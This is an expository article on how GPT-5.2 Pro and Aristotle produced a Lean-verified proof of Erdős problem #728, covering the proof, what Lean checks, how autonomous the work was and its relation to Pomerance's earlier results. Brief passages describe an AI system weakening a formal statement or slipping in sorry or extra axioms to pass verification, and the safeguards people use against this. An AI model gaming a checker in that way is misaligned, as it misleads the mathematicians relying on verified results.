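The argument works only for very large M, and even M = 10¹⁰⁰ is too small when c = 1. In that case log M is 230.3, so k is 230 and the primes to check go up to 460. The logarithm of 230.3 is 5.44, which makes the allowance t equal to 55. The largest of the primes is 457, and in base 457 the proof examines only the last 33 digits of m. About 16 of these will be large, so the digit requirement guarantees only 9 carries. J is 0 because 457 is greater than k, but the allowance alone is 55, so the chain of inequalities fails. At this size the comparison fails for every prime up to 460 except 2.

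Sothanaphan's constants are larger than necessary. At this M, an allowance of 12 would be enough to keep the spike total below a third of the interval. The argument would still fail, because its bound on the number of m with too few large digits is more than 50 times the number of integers in the interval and so gives no information.

The table below shows how the comparison changes as M grows, for c = 1 and the largest prime up to 2k. Once M is large, the condition is hardest to satisfy for this prime. The last column includes an extra margin of 3 that Sothanaphan adds to the condition.

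| M | k | Half the expected number of large digits | Number required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 8 | 58 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,302 | 61 | 81 |
| 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 3,453 | 88 | 85 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 23,025 | 482 | 104 |

At M = 10¹⁵⁰⁰, the condition also holds for all the smaller primes, and the two totals show that fewer than three in a million numbers between M and 2M fail any test.

The reason is that the number of digits grows faster than the allowance. In base p, a number of size M has about log M/log p digits. The largest prime to check is about 2c log M, so even in that base the number of digits grows like log M/log log M. The allowance and the largest possible J grow only like log log M. Squaring M doubles log M, so the number of digits in a base near 2k almost doubles, while log log M increases by only log 2, or 0.69, and the allowance by about 7. After enough squarings, the number of digits outgrows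 the allowance, whatever the constants. A larger c means that there are more primes to check and that M must be larger before this happens. The proof only needs to produce infinitely many triples, so it does not matter how large the first one is.

Solutions exist at sizes where the argument produces none. For instance, C(1010, 10) divides C(2000, 1000), so n = 2000, a = 1010 and b = 1000 is a solution with a gap of 10, about 1.3 times log n. This solution fails V_p ≤ κ_p at p = 3, because 1000 is 1101001 in base 3, which doubles without a carry, while 1008 is a multiple of 9. The divisibility still holds because the product of the numbers from 1001 to 1010 has four factors of 3 and 10! also has four, so they cancel. The inequality is sufficient for a solution but not necessary, so the proof misses some solutions by using it, but the condition is easy to count.

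### Larger gaps

According to Sothanaphan, Tao noticed that the argument still works when k is larger than a multiple of log n, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c > 0. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n. With c = 0.8 and n = 10¹⁰⁰, it is about 187,000, while log n is about 230, although at that size the comparison only indicates how fast the two expressions grow.

The limit comes from the union bound over the digit tests. If k is larger, there are more primes to check, roughly as many as k itself up to a logarithmic factor. The largest of them are also bigger, so m has fewer digits in those bases, only about log M/log k. The chance that m has too few large digits for one such prime is therefore about e^(−A log M/log k) for some constant A. The sum over all the primes is small provided that

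log k < A log M/log k,

or (log k)² < A log M. This allows log k to be as large as a constant times √log M, which is Tao's range. The allowance for spikes has to grow as well, from a multiple of log log M to one of √log M, but for small c there are still enough large digits to cover it.

Sothanaphan later worked out with ChatGPT how large the constant c can be. The sharper version of the argument counts all carries instead of only those from large digits. On average, half of all places carry, even in base 3, where only a third of the digits are large. The argument then works for every c below √(log 2), or about 0.83, and for almost all m. Pomerance's proof has the same limit.

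A rough calculation suggests that this limit is real and not an artefact of the method. For a prime p slightly larger than k, each base-p digit of a random m has a probability of about one half of producing no carry when m is doubled. When k = exp(c√log M), m has about √log M/c digits in that base, so the probability of no carry in any digit is around exp(−(log 2/c)√log M). There are around exp(c√log M) primes of this size. Once c > log 2/c, or equivalently c > √(log 2), a typical m is expected to have at least one prime that divides a member of the block and for which there is no carry. Sothanaphan could not turn this into a proof. Pomerance proves the much weaker result that if the divisibility holds for almost all m, then k must grow more slowly than every fixed positive power of m.

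## What the Lean check guarantees

The proof the forum accepted on 6 January was a Lean file. The Lean check establishes that the theorem in the file is true. People still have to check that this theorem answers the clarified problem and that the English version of the proof is correct.

### How Aristotle searches for a proof

Aristotle starts from a Lean file in which the word "sorry" marks each missing proof. Its main component is a search algorithm that tries to replace every "sorry" with a proof, one step at a time. Each step starts from a list of goals, which are the statements still to prove, and the facts available for proving them. A large language model proposes a next step, usually a short command that simplifies a goal or splits it into several. Lean runs the command and returns either an error or the new goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

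There are far too many possible steps to try them all, so the same language model estimates how promising each goal is. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* describes how the search uses these estimates. One successful step is enough to prove a goal, but a step succeeds only if the search proves every goal it leaves behind. For #728, a step might split the inequality V_p ≤ κ_p into two cases, primes above 2k and primes up to 2k. The first case is short, but the step fails unless the search also proves the second. The algorithm therefore picks the most promising step and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals first.

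The algorithm also tries to prove the negation of a goal, so it can abandon goals that are false. This also helps find mistakes in what people have written. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Tao's real analysis textbook, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as stated and gave a counterexample to each.

For harder theorems, a second component writes an informal proof, rearranges it into a chain of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The search algorithm tries to prove the lemmas before attempting the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the second component keeps the lemmas that were proved, writes new ones and starts another round. A third component solves plane geometry problems and has no role in a question about factorials.

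If the user supplies an informal proof, Aristotle includes it in the language model's prompt as a guide, alongside the current goal. Harmonic encouraged the model to follow such guides by discarding training examples in which the formal proof strayed from the informal one, but Lean's check alone determines whether the final proof is accepted. In its own informal draft for one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Aristotle confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. The finished Lean proof kept the draft's main ideas and corrected the error.

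### The Lean files of January

Barreto ran Aristotle once on each of GPT-5.2 Pro's two arguments, and the second run produced the full proof of 6 January. The Decoder reported that Aristotle repaired minor errors. This fits Harmonic's description of the system's design, but Harmonic was describing the 2025 system, and Barreto may have used a later version.

Alexeev's simplified version from the same day is a public file named Erdos728b.lean. Google DeepMind credits the formalisation to Alexeev, using Aristotle, and does not mention the earlier Lean proof from Barreto's run.

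Sothanaphan lists where each of the fourteen lemmas in the writeup appears in Alexeev's file. These are some of the main ones:

| Step in the proof | Name in the Lean file |
|---|---|
| Kummer's theorem on carries | padicValNat_choose (from Mathlib) |
| Primes above 2k | lemma_p_gt_2k |
| Large digits cause carries | lemma_forced_carries_smallp |
| The Chernoff bound | lemma_chernoff_inequality and lemma_chernoff_binomial |
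| Numbers with too few large digits | lemma_bad_carries_bound |
| Numbers with a spike | lemma_spike_count_bound |
| Some m passes every test | lemma_good_m_exists_any_c |

The English writeup and the Lean file correspond closely but not exactly. The writeup cites the Chernoff bound as a standard fact, while the Lean file includes lemmas that prove it. The bound on the factors of p in C(m + k, k) is a separate lemma in the writeup but part of a longer proof about small primes in the Lean file. The Lean file also relies on a lemma about how evenly remainders are spread over the interval. The English proof never uses this lemma, and Sothanaphan includes it only to match the file.

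### What Lean checks and what people check

Lean's kernel checks that each step of the file follows from earlier ones and from the axioms. The two obvious ways to get around this check are to leave a "sorry" in the file, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof by means of a special axiom called sorryAx, or to declare a convenient claim as a new axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and either workaround would show up there. A proof in ordinary mathematics normally needs only Lean's three standard axioms. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the proof has no gaps and no unsound axioms. Anyone with the right versions of Lean and Mathlib can check this for Alexeev's file by running it and listing the theorem's axioms.

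Checking the statement requires people who can read Lean and know what the problem was meant to ask. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, which describes a set of 68 Erdős problems for testing AI, likewise cautions that a proof that passes Lean's checks is reliable as long as the problem is formalised correctly. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could make the statement easier, on purpose or by accident. Harmonic's staff therefore translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Alexeev also wrote the final statement of another Erdős problem, #367, by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

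Lean did not check the English proof, so someone who understands the mathematics needs to check it separately. A mistake in it would mislead readers, but the theorem would still be true.

### The formal statement, clause by clause

Google DeepMind keeps its Lean version of #728 in *Formal Conjectures*, a public repository of mathematical conjectures stated in Lean. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 problem statements from the same repository, so errors there would affect more than one problem. The statement of #728 consists of these parts:

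| In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `True` | The answer to the question is yes |
| `∀ᶠ ε in nhdsWithin 0 (Set.Ioi 0)` | For every positive ε below some threshold |
| `C > 0` and `C' > C` | For every positive C and every larger C′ |
| `∃ a b n` with `0 < n` | There are whole numbers a, b and n, with n positive |
| `ε * n < a` and `ε * n < b` | Both a and b are greater than εn |
| The clause with the factorials | a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! |
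| `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` | The gap is greater than C log n |
| `a + b < n + C' * Real.log n` | The gap is less than C′ log n |

Some of Lean's conventions can change the meaning of a statement that looks right. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero in Lean, so 6 − 8 equals 0. If a + b could be smaller than n, the factorial (a + b − n)! would become 0! = 1, and the theorem would no longer state the intended result. The lower bound on the gap between a + b and n rules this out. Lean also sets log 0 equal to 0, but this has no effect here because n is positive. The case n = 1 is also excluded, because log 1 = 0 leaves no room between the two bounds.

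The order of the quantifiers matters more. The threshold for ε comes first, so it cannot depend on C or C′. If C and C′ came first, the theorem would be trivial. For example, suppose C = 3, C′ = 3.1, n = b = 1000 and a = 21. Then a!b! and n!(a + b − n)! both equal 21!·1000!, and the gap a + b − n = 21 lies between C log n ≈ 20.7 and C′ log n ≈ 21.4, as required. The condition a > εn holds for every ε below 0.021, so this one triple would work for all sufficiently small ε. The same method works for any other C and C′. The English phrase "let ε be sufficiently small and C, C′ > 0" could describe either order.

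For each choice of ε, C and C′, the statement requires only one triple, whereas Sothanaphan's theorem gives infinitely many. A single triple can be trivial even with the correct order of quantifiers. For example, if C = 4 and C′ = 5, then a = b = n = 10 satisfies every condition for small ε, because the gap a + b − n = 10 lies between 4 log 10 ≈ 9.2 and 5 log 10 ≈ 11.5.

This does not weaken the theorem, because it has to hold for every pair C < C′, however close together. If we divide the range from 4 to 5 into a thousand narrower ranges, the theorem gives a triple for each one whose ratio of gap to log n lies in that range, so the triples are all different. The same argument works for any number of ranges, so infinitely many triples have a ratio between 4 and 5. The known trivial families can account for only finitely many of these, because once ε is fixed, the gap in each family is at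 least about εn, which is less than 5 log n for only finitely many n.

The upper bound C′ log n also nearly replaces Bloom's condition that a and b be at most (1 − ε)n, since it keeps both below (1 − ε)n + C′ log n. Applying the theorem with 2ε in place of ε lowers this limit to (1 − 2ε)n + C′ log n, which is below (1 − ε)n for large n because log n grows much more slowly than n. With ε = 0.1 and C′ = 5, for example, a and b are less than 0.8n + 5 log n, which is below 0.9n from n = 283 onwards. There are infinitely many triples, so some have n that large.

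The final theorem in Alexeev's file is named erdos_728_fc, where "fc" presumably refers to Formal Conjectures. Sothanaphan describes the file as a full formal proof of the writeup's main theorem, which covers every ε below 1/2 and explicitly states the upper limit on a and b. That theorem directly implies Google DeepMind's statement, which implies the clarified problem for small ε by the arguments above. Either version is therefore enough to settle #728.

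### Problem #124: a correct proof of an easier question

A Lean statement can match a published question exactly and still differ from the question people care about. In late November 2025, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem #124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of given numbers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, replied that someone familiar with the Erdős problems first had to confirm the formal statement. He had not read it carefully but suspected an issue with Google DeepMind's version.

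Bloom then confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But #124 has two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on it. The easier one comes from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. They omit a hypothesis, and without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Bloom compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem. He suggested that Erdős may have miswritten the question in 1997, but called this pure speculation.

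Neither Lean nor a comparison of the formal statement with the 1997 text could have revealed the difference. Someone had to read the 1996 paper to find it. Aristotle's attempts to disprove its goals would not have helped either, because they can expose a misformalisation only if it makes the statement false, as with the textbook exercises, and the easier version of #124 was true.

The first proof of #728 had a similar problem. The second is much less vulnerable to this, because its theorem covers every version of the question that people have proposed. The problem also uses only whole numbers, factorials and logarithms, which Mathlib defines, so there is less room for error than in many other fields. Buzzard pointed out in the same discussion that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, could not be stated in Mathlib because it lacked definitions of the two quantities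 the conjecture compares.

### When the formal and informal proofs differ

Conversely, the Lean statement can be correct while the English proof is wrong. In *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*, van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) describe such a case from their work on problem #650. They gave Aristotle a draft proof from GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, to formalise. They discovered that one step of the draft was wrong only after Aristotle had finished, which confused them because Lean had already accepted the proof.

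The faulty step had to give each number in a set a pair of its multiples, one on each side of a central point, so that no two numbers shared a pair. Suppose the largest number is 15 and the multiples must lie strictly between 0 and 30, with 15 excluded. The nearest multiples of 6 on either side of 15 are 12 and 18, but these are also the nearest multiples of 3. In the draft, two numbers could get the same pair. To find out how the Lean proof avoided this, van Doorn and colleagues translated the proof back into ordinary mathematics. They found that Aristotle had used a different rule, which gives 3 the pair 9 and 21 in this example, and they adopted it in their paper.

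A Lean proof based on an informal argument does not certify that argument. GPT-5.2 Pro's prose argument for #728 may therefore contain errors that do not appear in the Lean proof, or may differ from it in more than the minor points that The Decoder mentions. Sothanaphan avoided this risk by starting with a proof that Lean had already accepted and translating it into English.

The translation can still introduce errors, and ChatGPT wrote a large part of the text. Sothanaphan checked all of it by hand to the standard of a journal submission, but acknowledged that mistakes were possible.

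The writeup contains at least one small mistake. It calls m bad for a prime p if fewer than μ/2 of m's last L digits are large, but then counts the remainders with at most μ/2 large digits and describes the two conditions as exactly the same. They differ when exactly μ/2 digits are large. The proof still works because it needs only an upper bound on the number of bad m, and the second condition includes all of them. A reader can easily miss the difference between "fewer than" and "at most", but Lean would have rejected the claim that the conditions are equivalent.

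## How autonomous the solution was

Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the correctness of the proof of #728 doesn't show how much people helped. Evidence of that has to come from the people who took part.

### What counts as autonomous

A mathematical result is autonomous here if no human supplied a mathematical idea, meaning anything that goes into the proof, such as a strategy, a lemma, a construction or the repair of a faulty step. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k and counting carries are both ideas of this kind. If Barreto had suggested either, the solution would not have been autonomous, even if the AI systems had done everything else.

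This definition allows people to be involved. Someone can pick a problem, type it in, ask the model to try again, copy the answer into another program and post the result without adding an idea. They can also ask a second copy of the model to check the first copy's answer for errors, because any corrections still come from a machine.

OpenAI applied much the same standard to another GPT-5.2 Pro proof, about whether more data always improves learning in a simple case where the data follow a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation. The researchers asked the model to solve the open problem directly, without giving it a strategy, intermediate arguments or an outline. They then checked the model's proof themselves and had outside experts review it.

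An autonomous solution is also not necessarily original, because a model can recall a published proof without help from its operator. Switching off web access stops a model from looking up a proof while it works, but not from recalling one from its training data, which may be how GPT-5 came to reproduce Alon's argument.

### From 4 to 6 January

According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Barreto and Price began by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's website. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which may explain how they got access to GPT-5.2 Pro, since it was available only to paying users.

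The history of #728 comes mainly from an appendix to Sothanaphan's writeup, which summarises the forum thread. On 4 January, Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording of the problem was vague, so someone had to choose an interpretation before there was a definite statement to prove. Sothanaphan does not specify whether Barreto or the model chose it.

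Forum members then discussed the problem's wording and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its earlier argument could be upgraded to handle the version that the forum now regarded as the real problem. The model's answer was yes. Barreto ran Aristotle on this new response, and on 6 January it produced the formal proof that the forum accepted.

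In this account, GPT-5.2 Pro received only one human message about the mathematics between its first argument and its second. Sothanaphan does not reproduce that message or the original prompt. He links to his own conversations with ChatGPT, but these are about explaining and extending the finished proof, so they don't show how the systems found it.

The amount of prompting can vary widely between problems. Price wrote on the forum that the model had solved #1196, a later success, in one go in about 80 minutes, whereas #851 had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. A continuation may be no more than "keep going", which adds no mathematics, but each one is a chance to pass on a hint and gives an outsider another message to check. If Sothanaphan's history is complete, #728 was much closer to #1196 than to #851.

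### Which model and which operator

GPT-5.2 Pro probably found the argument. Sothanaphan, who took part in the forum discussion, attributes both the first argument and its extension to Pro, and The Decoder also credits Pro with the proof of 4 January. One report instead says that GPT-5.2 did the mathematics and Pro wrote it up. This confusion may arise because "GPT-5.2" can mean the whole family of models or one of its cheaper versions. Which version found the argument doesn't affect whether a human supplied an idea, but it does matter for judging what each version can do.

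Aristotle's contribution is harder to measure. It automatically repaired minor errors, which supports the case for autonomy because a person who did the same would have been contributing mathematics. However, The Decoder, which reported the repairs, describes only the proof of 4 January and does not mention the second run, so it is unclear whether the argument behind the final proof needed any repairs.

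Barreto's role is better documented than Price's. Sothanaphan credits Barreto with producing the original proofs but thanks Leeham only for joining the discussion. Leeham is probably Price, since the username sounds like "Liam". Quanta Magazine describes a joint project, which fits Scientific American's account of how the two friends chose and tried problems. But none of this evidence links Price to a specific step in the solution of #728.

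### The disputed human observation

Around the time of the second proof, some people believed that it relied on a mathematical observation by a human. Sothanaphan writes that this would have made the result "not autonomous", which matches the definition above. The suspicion was reasonable, because several people who understood the problem had discussed it in public between the two runs, and Barreto was reading their comments. He could easily have copied a useful remark into his next prompt.

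Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that he had not given the model any human observation. Tao then vouched that the result was autonomous, which, according to Sothanaphan, helped cement the consensus.

Barreto's account is more direct evidence than Tao's support because Barreto knew what he had typed, though he also had a stake in the answer. Tao had followed the discussion and is an excellent judge of what counts as a mathematical idea, but he had not operated the systems. His support shows that a careful expert found Barreto's account convincing. Barreto's readiness to admit his mistake over #333 is also some reason to think he would have acknowledged a human contribution.

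### The message of 5 January

Even if Barreto's account is entirely accurate, he told the model that its first answer was not enough. This is probably one reason Tao wrote "more or less autonomously".

The message contained an idea only if it suggested how to prove the result, not just what to prove. Asking "Can your argument handle this version?" sets a goal, while "Your argument handles this version if you take M large enough" would supply a step. According to Sothanaphan, Barreto asked a question like the first, which someone who could not follow the proof could have asked after reading the forum. Operators do sometimes work with very little understanding of the problem. Price, for example, told Scientific American about #1196, "I didn't know what the problem was".

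However, by asking about an upgrade, Barreto hinted that the existing argument was worth keeping, when the model might otherwise have started again with a different method. The hint was good advice if the first argument resembled the final one, where a larger constant only requires a larger M. But this is the obvious question to ask about any partial result, and Barreto could ask it without knowing that the answer was yes. Journal referees often ask a similar question, whether a theorem extends to a more general case, and authors may thank them for it but do not usually add them as co-authors.

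Language models often agree with a suggestion and then give a faulty argument, so the model's "yes" meant little by itself. The reply was valuable because Aristotle could turn the new argument into a proof that Lean accepted. No person had to find the errors or tell the model which step to change.

Without the feedback, however, the work would have ended on 4 January with a partial result, because neither system had recognised that the theorem fell short of the intended question. The AI systems found the proof autonomously, but it is less accurate to say that they solved #728 without help. In Sothanaphan's history, the "fully" in "fully resolved autonomously" marks the contrast with the partial result of 4 January and does not mean that the process was fully autonomous. The Decoder's subheading that GPT-5.2 Pro cracked the problem "on its own" goes further than either Sothanaphan or Tao,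 and leaves out Aristotle.

### Choosing the problem, fixing its meaning and stopping

Choosing a problem can take mathematical judgement. An expert who recognises that a standard method should solve an old question has already done part of the work, and may hint at the method by choosing that question. There is little sign that Barreto and Price chose #728 this way. If they were still picking problems at random or working through batches, their choice gave the model no information about how to solve it.

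The Decoder reports Tao's estimate that only about one to two percent of the open Erdős problems are simple enough for current AI tools to solve with minimal human help. Someone picking at random would therefore need to try 50 to 100 problems, on average, to find one. Unreported failures make #728 weaker evidence of how reliable the systems are, but they do not mean that a human contributed an idea to the proof. In some workflows, a mathematician contributes by reading through many wrong proofs to find the correct one, but for #728, Lean could reject a wrong proof without anyone's judgement.

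Humans made a more substantial contribution by settling what the problem meant, because they needed mathematics to exclude the trivial solutions and to see that the first theorem fell short. In many research projects, finding the right question is the hardest part, and whoever finds it gets much of the credit.

It is fair to count the forum's work on the problem statement as posing the problem rather than solving it, because people who solve a problem normally receive it from someone else. Forum members settled on the final version only after seeing what the AI could prove, but they chose a version that its existing proof did not cover.

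People also decided when the work was finished. Lean verified the proof, but people on the forum judged that the theorem answered the question and that apparently nobody had published a solution before. These judgements did not change the proof of 6 January, which came before the simplified version and the writeup.

Barreto connected the two AI systems and relayed the forum's verdict to them, which the definition treats as clerical work. A short program could pass GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to Aristotle and start the run, but it would be much harder to automate reading a forum thread, deciding that its members had reached a consensus and stating the problem they had agreed on. Sothanaphan describes the "system" as a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, but that combination needed a person to operate it.

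### Google DeepMind's "semi-autonomous" label

Google DeepMind used a more cautious word, "semi-autonomous", for a similar project. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used Gemini, Google's family of language models, to work systematically through 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. "Semi-autonomous" refers to how the team sorted the answers rather than to how much of the mathematics people supplied. An AI system checked the candidate solutions, which were in ordinary language, and discarded most of the unpromising ones. Human experts then judged whether the remaining solutions were correct and new.

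Few people have the expertise to do this judging. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with a mathematical contribution. Barreto is one of them, so he took part in both projects.

The two labels are compatible. "Semi-autonomous" describes the whole process of getting from a list of open problems to a set of accepted results, and Feng and colleagues still call some of the individual solutions autonomous. Barreto's process was semi-autonomous in the same sense. Correctness was checked in Lean, but people still had to compare the theorem with the question and search the literature. In one respect, #728 involved more human input than a single pass over a list of problems, because the model received feedback and tried again.

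The table compares what people did in four projects that used AI to solve open problems. The last is Epoch AI's benchmark.

| Project | Before the AI answered | After it answered |
|---|---|---|
| #728 | Chose the problem from Bloom's website | Told the model that its first result was partial, judged the final theorem and searched the literature |
| OpenAI's example about learning from data | Posed the question, with no strategy or outline | Checked the proof and consulted outside experts |
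| Feng and colleagues | Took 700 conjectures labelled open | Judged correctness and novelty, after an AI filter |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Fixed 68 problems and their Lean statements | Left the checking of proofs to a program |

The benchmark has the strictest rules. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the models receive no human guidance and work inside a fixed, published harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Every model attempts the same problems under the same conditions. Comparator, the program that checks the proofs, comes from the organisation that develops Lean, and its designers built it to withstand deliberate cheating.

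Epoch AI justifies this strictness by pointing out that the methods people have used to get AI to solve Erdős problems have been opaque, which applies to #728 as well. Outsiders often cannot tell how many people tried or which problems they tried. With a published harness, they can see what the model was told and rerun the procedure. For #728, they depend largely on what Barreto and the forum reported.

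Under the benchmark's rules, the partial result of 4 January would have counted as a failure, and no one could have sent the follow-up question. But the model would have had an exact Lean statement from the start, so it would not have had to guess which version people meant. A benchmark of this kind includes in its problem statements much of the information that Barreto passed from the forum to GPT-5.2 Pro.

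## How new the solution was

Even if the AI systems worked without help, they could have found an old proof, so the novelty of the solution needs separate evidence. The statement, the proof or the method could be new. A statement is new if nobody had proved it before. A proof is new if nobody had written down that argument, even if the statement already had a different proof. For example, a fresh argument for Pythagoras's theorem is a new proof of an old statement. A method is new if nobody had used the technique, or at least not on this type of problem. The first person to multiply two particular enormous numbers establishes a new statement, but uses a method taught in school.

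As far as anyone knows, the theorem of 6 January was new, but its method was old. Pomerance's work makes it possible to say fairly exactly how far the theorem was from what mathematicians had already published.

### The searches for an earlier solution

The first known search for an existing solution to #728 came before the proof, on 15 December 2025, three weeks before Barreto's first announcement. Someone used ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which browses the web and writes a report with references. It evidently found no solution, because Bloom's website still listed the problem as open in January. KoishiChan searched again after the second proof and found none either. Tao added references to related work, and his announcement in January had already mentioned "similar results proven by similar methods".

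Among the related work Tao cites is Ford and Konyagin's *Divisibility of the Central Binomial Coefficient* (2019). It proves that, for each fixed power of n, including n itself, the share of n for which that power divides the central binomial coefficient C(2n, n) tends to a positive limit. The proof needed heavier tools than the proof of #728, including Fourier analysis. But the result does not settle #728, because it deals with the single number n, whereas #728 depends on a whole block of numbers, from m + 1 to m + k.

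A search that finds no earlier solution makes one less likely but doesn't rule it out, and how much less likely depends on who searched and for what. The December run could only look for the problem as the website then worded it, before the forum had agreed on the clarified problem. Differences in vocabulary also made the search harder. Pomerance's 2015 paper, the closest earlier work, is about which numbers divide the central binomial coefficient and never mentions the question about a!b!, so someone searching for Erdős's factorials could easily miss it.

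Pomerance's paper could also have been found by going through the later papers that cite the source of #728, a 1975 paper by Erdős and his co-authors. Pomerance cites it, although for a different result. A thorough search should include this step, and a specialist would also ask colleagues, as the forum eventually did by writing to Pomerance. Even then, the search could miss an argument that someone worked out years ago and never published.

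### What Pomerance proved in 2015

For every n, the number n + 1 divides C(2n, n), and the quotients are the Catalan numbers. Pomerance asked whether n + k also always divides C(2n, n) for some k other than 1.

The answer is no. With k = 2, n + 2 divides C(2n, n) for n = 3, since 5 divides 20, but not for n = 6, since 8 does not divide 924. Pomerance gives a short argument that there are infinitely many such exceptions. If n = 2ʲ − 2, then n + 2 = 2ʲ. In binary, n has j digits and the last one is 0, so adding n to itself causes at most j − 1 carries. By Kummer's theorem, C(2n, n) then has at most j − 1 factors of 2, so n + 2 does not divide it.

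His main theorem is that these exceptions are rare. For each fixed k ≥ 1, the set of n for which n + k divides C(2n, n) has asymptotic density 1. By contrast, n itself and n − k each divide C(2n, n) for fewer than a third of all n. The difference comes from the last digit of n in base p, where p is a large prime. If p divides n + 2, that digit is p − 2, and doubling it causes a carry. If p divides n, the digit is 0 and doubling it causes no carry, so the carry has to come from another digit.

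After the proof, Pomerance adds two remarks that bring the paper closer to #728. He says that the argument also shows that the whole product (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + k) divides C(2n, n) for almost all n, and that k may grow with n, "provided it does not do so too quickly". He gives no rate of growth and leaves the details to the reader.

Taken literally, these remarks do not solve the clarified problem. If the whole product divides C(2m, m), the extra factor k! is not needed, so Erdős's bound applies and k cannot be a large multiple of log m. The product version therefore covers only small constants, for which the result was never in doubt. A proof for large constants has to use k!.

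### The two proofs side by side

The AI proof follows the same plan as Pomerance's. Both use the last digits to handle large primes, then show that for small primes most numbers have many carries and few have a neighbour divisible by a very high power of the prime. In the table, D is the number of base-p digits that numbers up to the chosen limit can have.

| Step | Pomerance, 2015 | AI proof |
|---|---|---|
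| What has to divide the central binomial coefficient | n + k, with k fixed | C(m + k, k), with k about c log m |
| Large primes | From 2k upwards, the last digits of n are all at least p/2 | Above 2k, the last digits of m are all more than p/2 |
| Numbers with few carries | Direct count of digit strings with at most D/(5 log D) large digits | Chernoff bound on the last 90% or so of the digits |
| Rare high powers | More than D/(5 log D) factors of p in n + k | A spike, defined by a separate, lower limit |
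| Combining the primes | Adds up the exceptions | Adds up the exceptions |

The AI proof treats large primes in practically the same way as Pomerance does. He applies an argument about last digits to one number, n + k, and the AI proof applies the same argument to each of k numbers.

The digit counts differ in their details. For a large prime p and numbers with 1,000 digits in base p, Pomerance needs 29 carries, while the AI proof requires about 225 large digits. Pomerance counts strings of full length, including some that represent numbers beyond his limit x. This makes his count too high by a factor of at most p, but his argument still works because the primes involved are small. The AI proof avoids the overcount by ignoring the leading digits.

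For high powers, Pomerance uses the same threshold again. A typical n has more than D/(5 log D) carries, while n + k typically has no more than D/(5 log D) factors of p, so it follows immediately that the carries outnumber the factors. The AI proof sets two thresholds and needs an extra step to show that the one for carries is higher.

None of these differences helps the AI proof reach larger gaps. Pomerance's estimates already work when k is a multiple of log x, if one applies them to a block of k numbers instead of one. His bound on the numbers up to x with too few carries is

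6k²·x^(1 − 1/(5 log 2k)),

and his bound on those with a high power, multiplied by k because any member of the block could have one, is

2k²·x^(1 − 1/(5 + 5 log log x)).

As a share of x, both tend to zero as x grows. With x = 10³⁰⁰ and k = 690, which is log x rounded down, they are about 1.4% and 1.0% of x. At that size, the argument in Sothanaphan's writeup does not yet prove anything with the constants it uses. Neither author was trying to make the numbers small, so the comparison doesn't rank their methods, but it shows that the counting in the 2015 paper was strong enough for #728.

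The paper lacks one ingredient of the AI proof, the lemma about k!, which is equivalent to saying that C(m + k, k) divides the least common multiple of m + 1, …, m + k. For m = 5 and k = 2, for example, 21 divides 42. The 2015 estimates are enough to finish the proof once this lemma is added, but without it the argument fails when k is much above 0.72 log m. The lemma takes only a few lines to prove, so anyone reading the paper with the right question in mind would have been close to solving #728.

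### Pomerance's note of 2026

Pomerance covered this distance himself in the note he wrote after the forum contacted him, using a lemma identical to the one in the AI proof. The note, of which one version carries the date 27 January, contains two theorems, each for a set of m with asymptotic density 1:

- The product (m + 1)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for all k up to η log m, where η is any constant below 1/log 4, or about 0.72.
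- The binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for all k up to exp(0.8√(log m)).

The theorem on products gives an explicit constant for the 2015 remark and sharpens the 1975 statement, which had only "some positive c". The prime 2 sets the limit on k, but Pomerance also has to handle the prime 3 carefully. Only one base-3 digit in three is large, so if he counted only the carries from large digits, the prime 3 would restrict k to about 0.61 log m. He therefore groups the digits in threes and counts all the carries within each group. The average is 34/27 per group, or about 0.42 per digit, which raises the prime 3's limit to about 0.76 log m, above the limit from the prime 2.

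The theorem on binomial coefficients solves #728. Setting k to c log m, rounded down, gives the theorem of 6 January for any c, since exp(0.8√(log m)) exceeds c log m once m is large enough. The proof is the one from 2015 with a sharper count. Let K be the largest permitted k. Adding up the exceptions for all primes up to 2K gives a share of at most K·x^(−(2/3)/log 2K). With K = exp(0.8√(log x)), the second factor shrinks roughly like exp(−0.83√(log x)), so the product tends to zero because 0.83 is slightly larger than 0.8.

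Aristotle has formalised the note in Lean as well. Sothanaphan then revised the writeup to match it. His first general version of the AI argument had small, unspecified constants. The sharper version he worked out with ChatGPT matches Pomerance's limits for both products and binomial coefficients.

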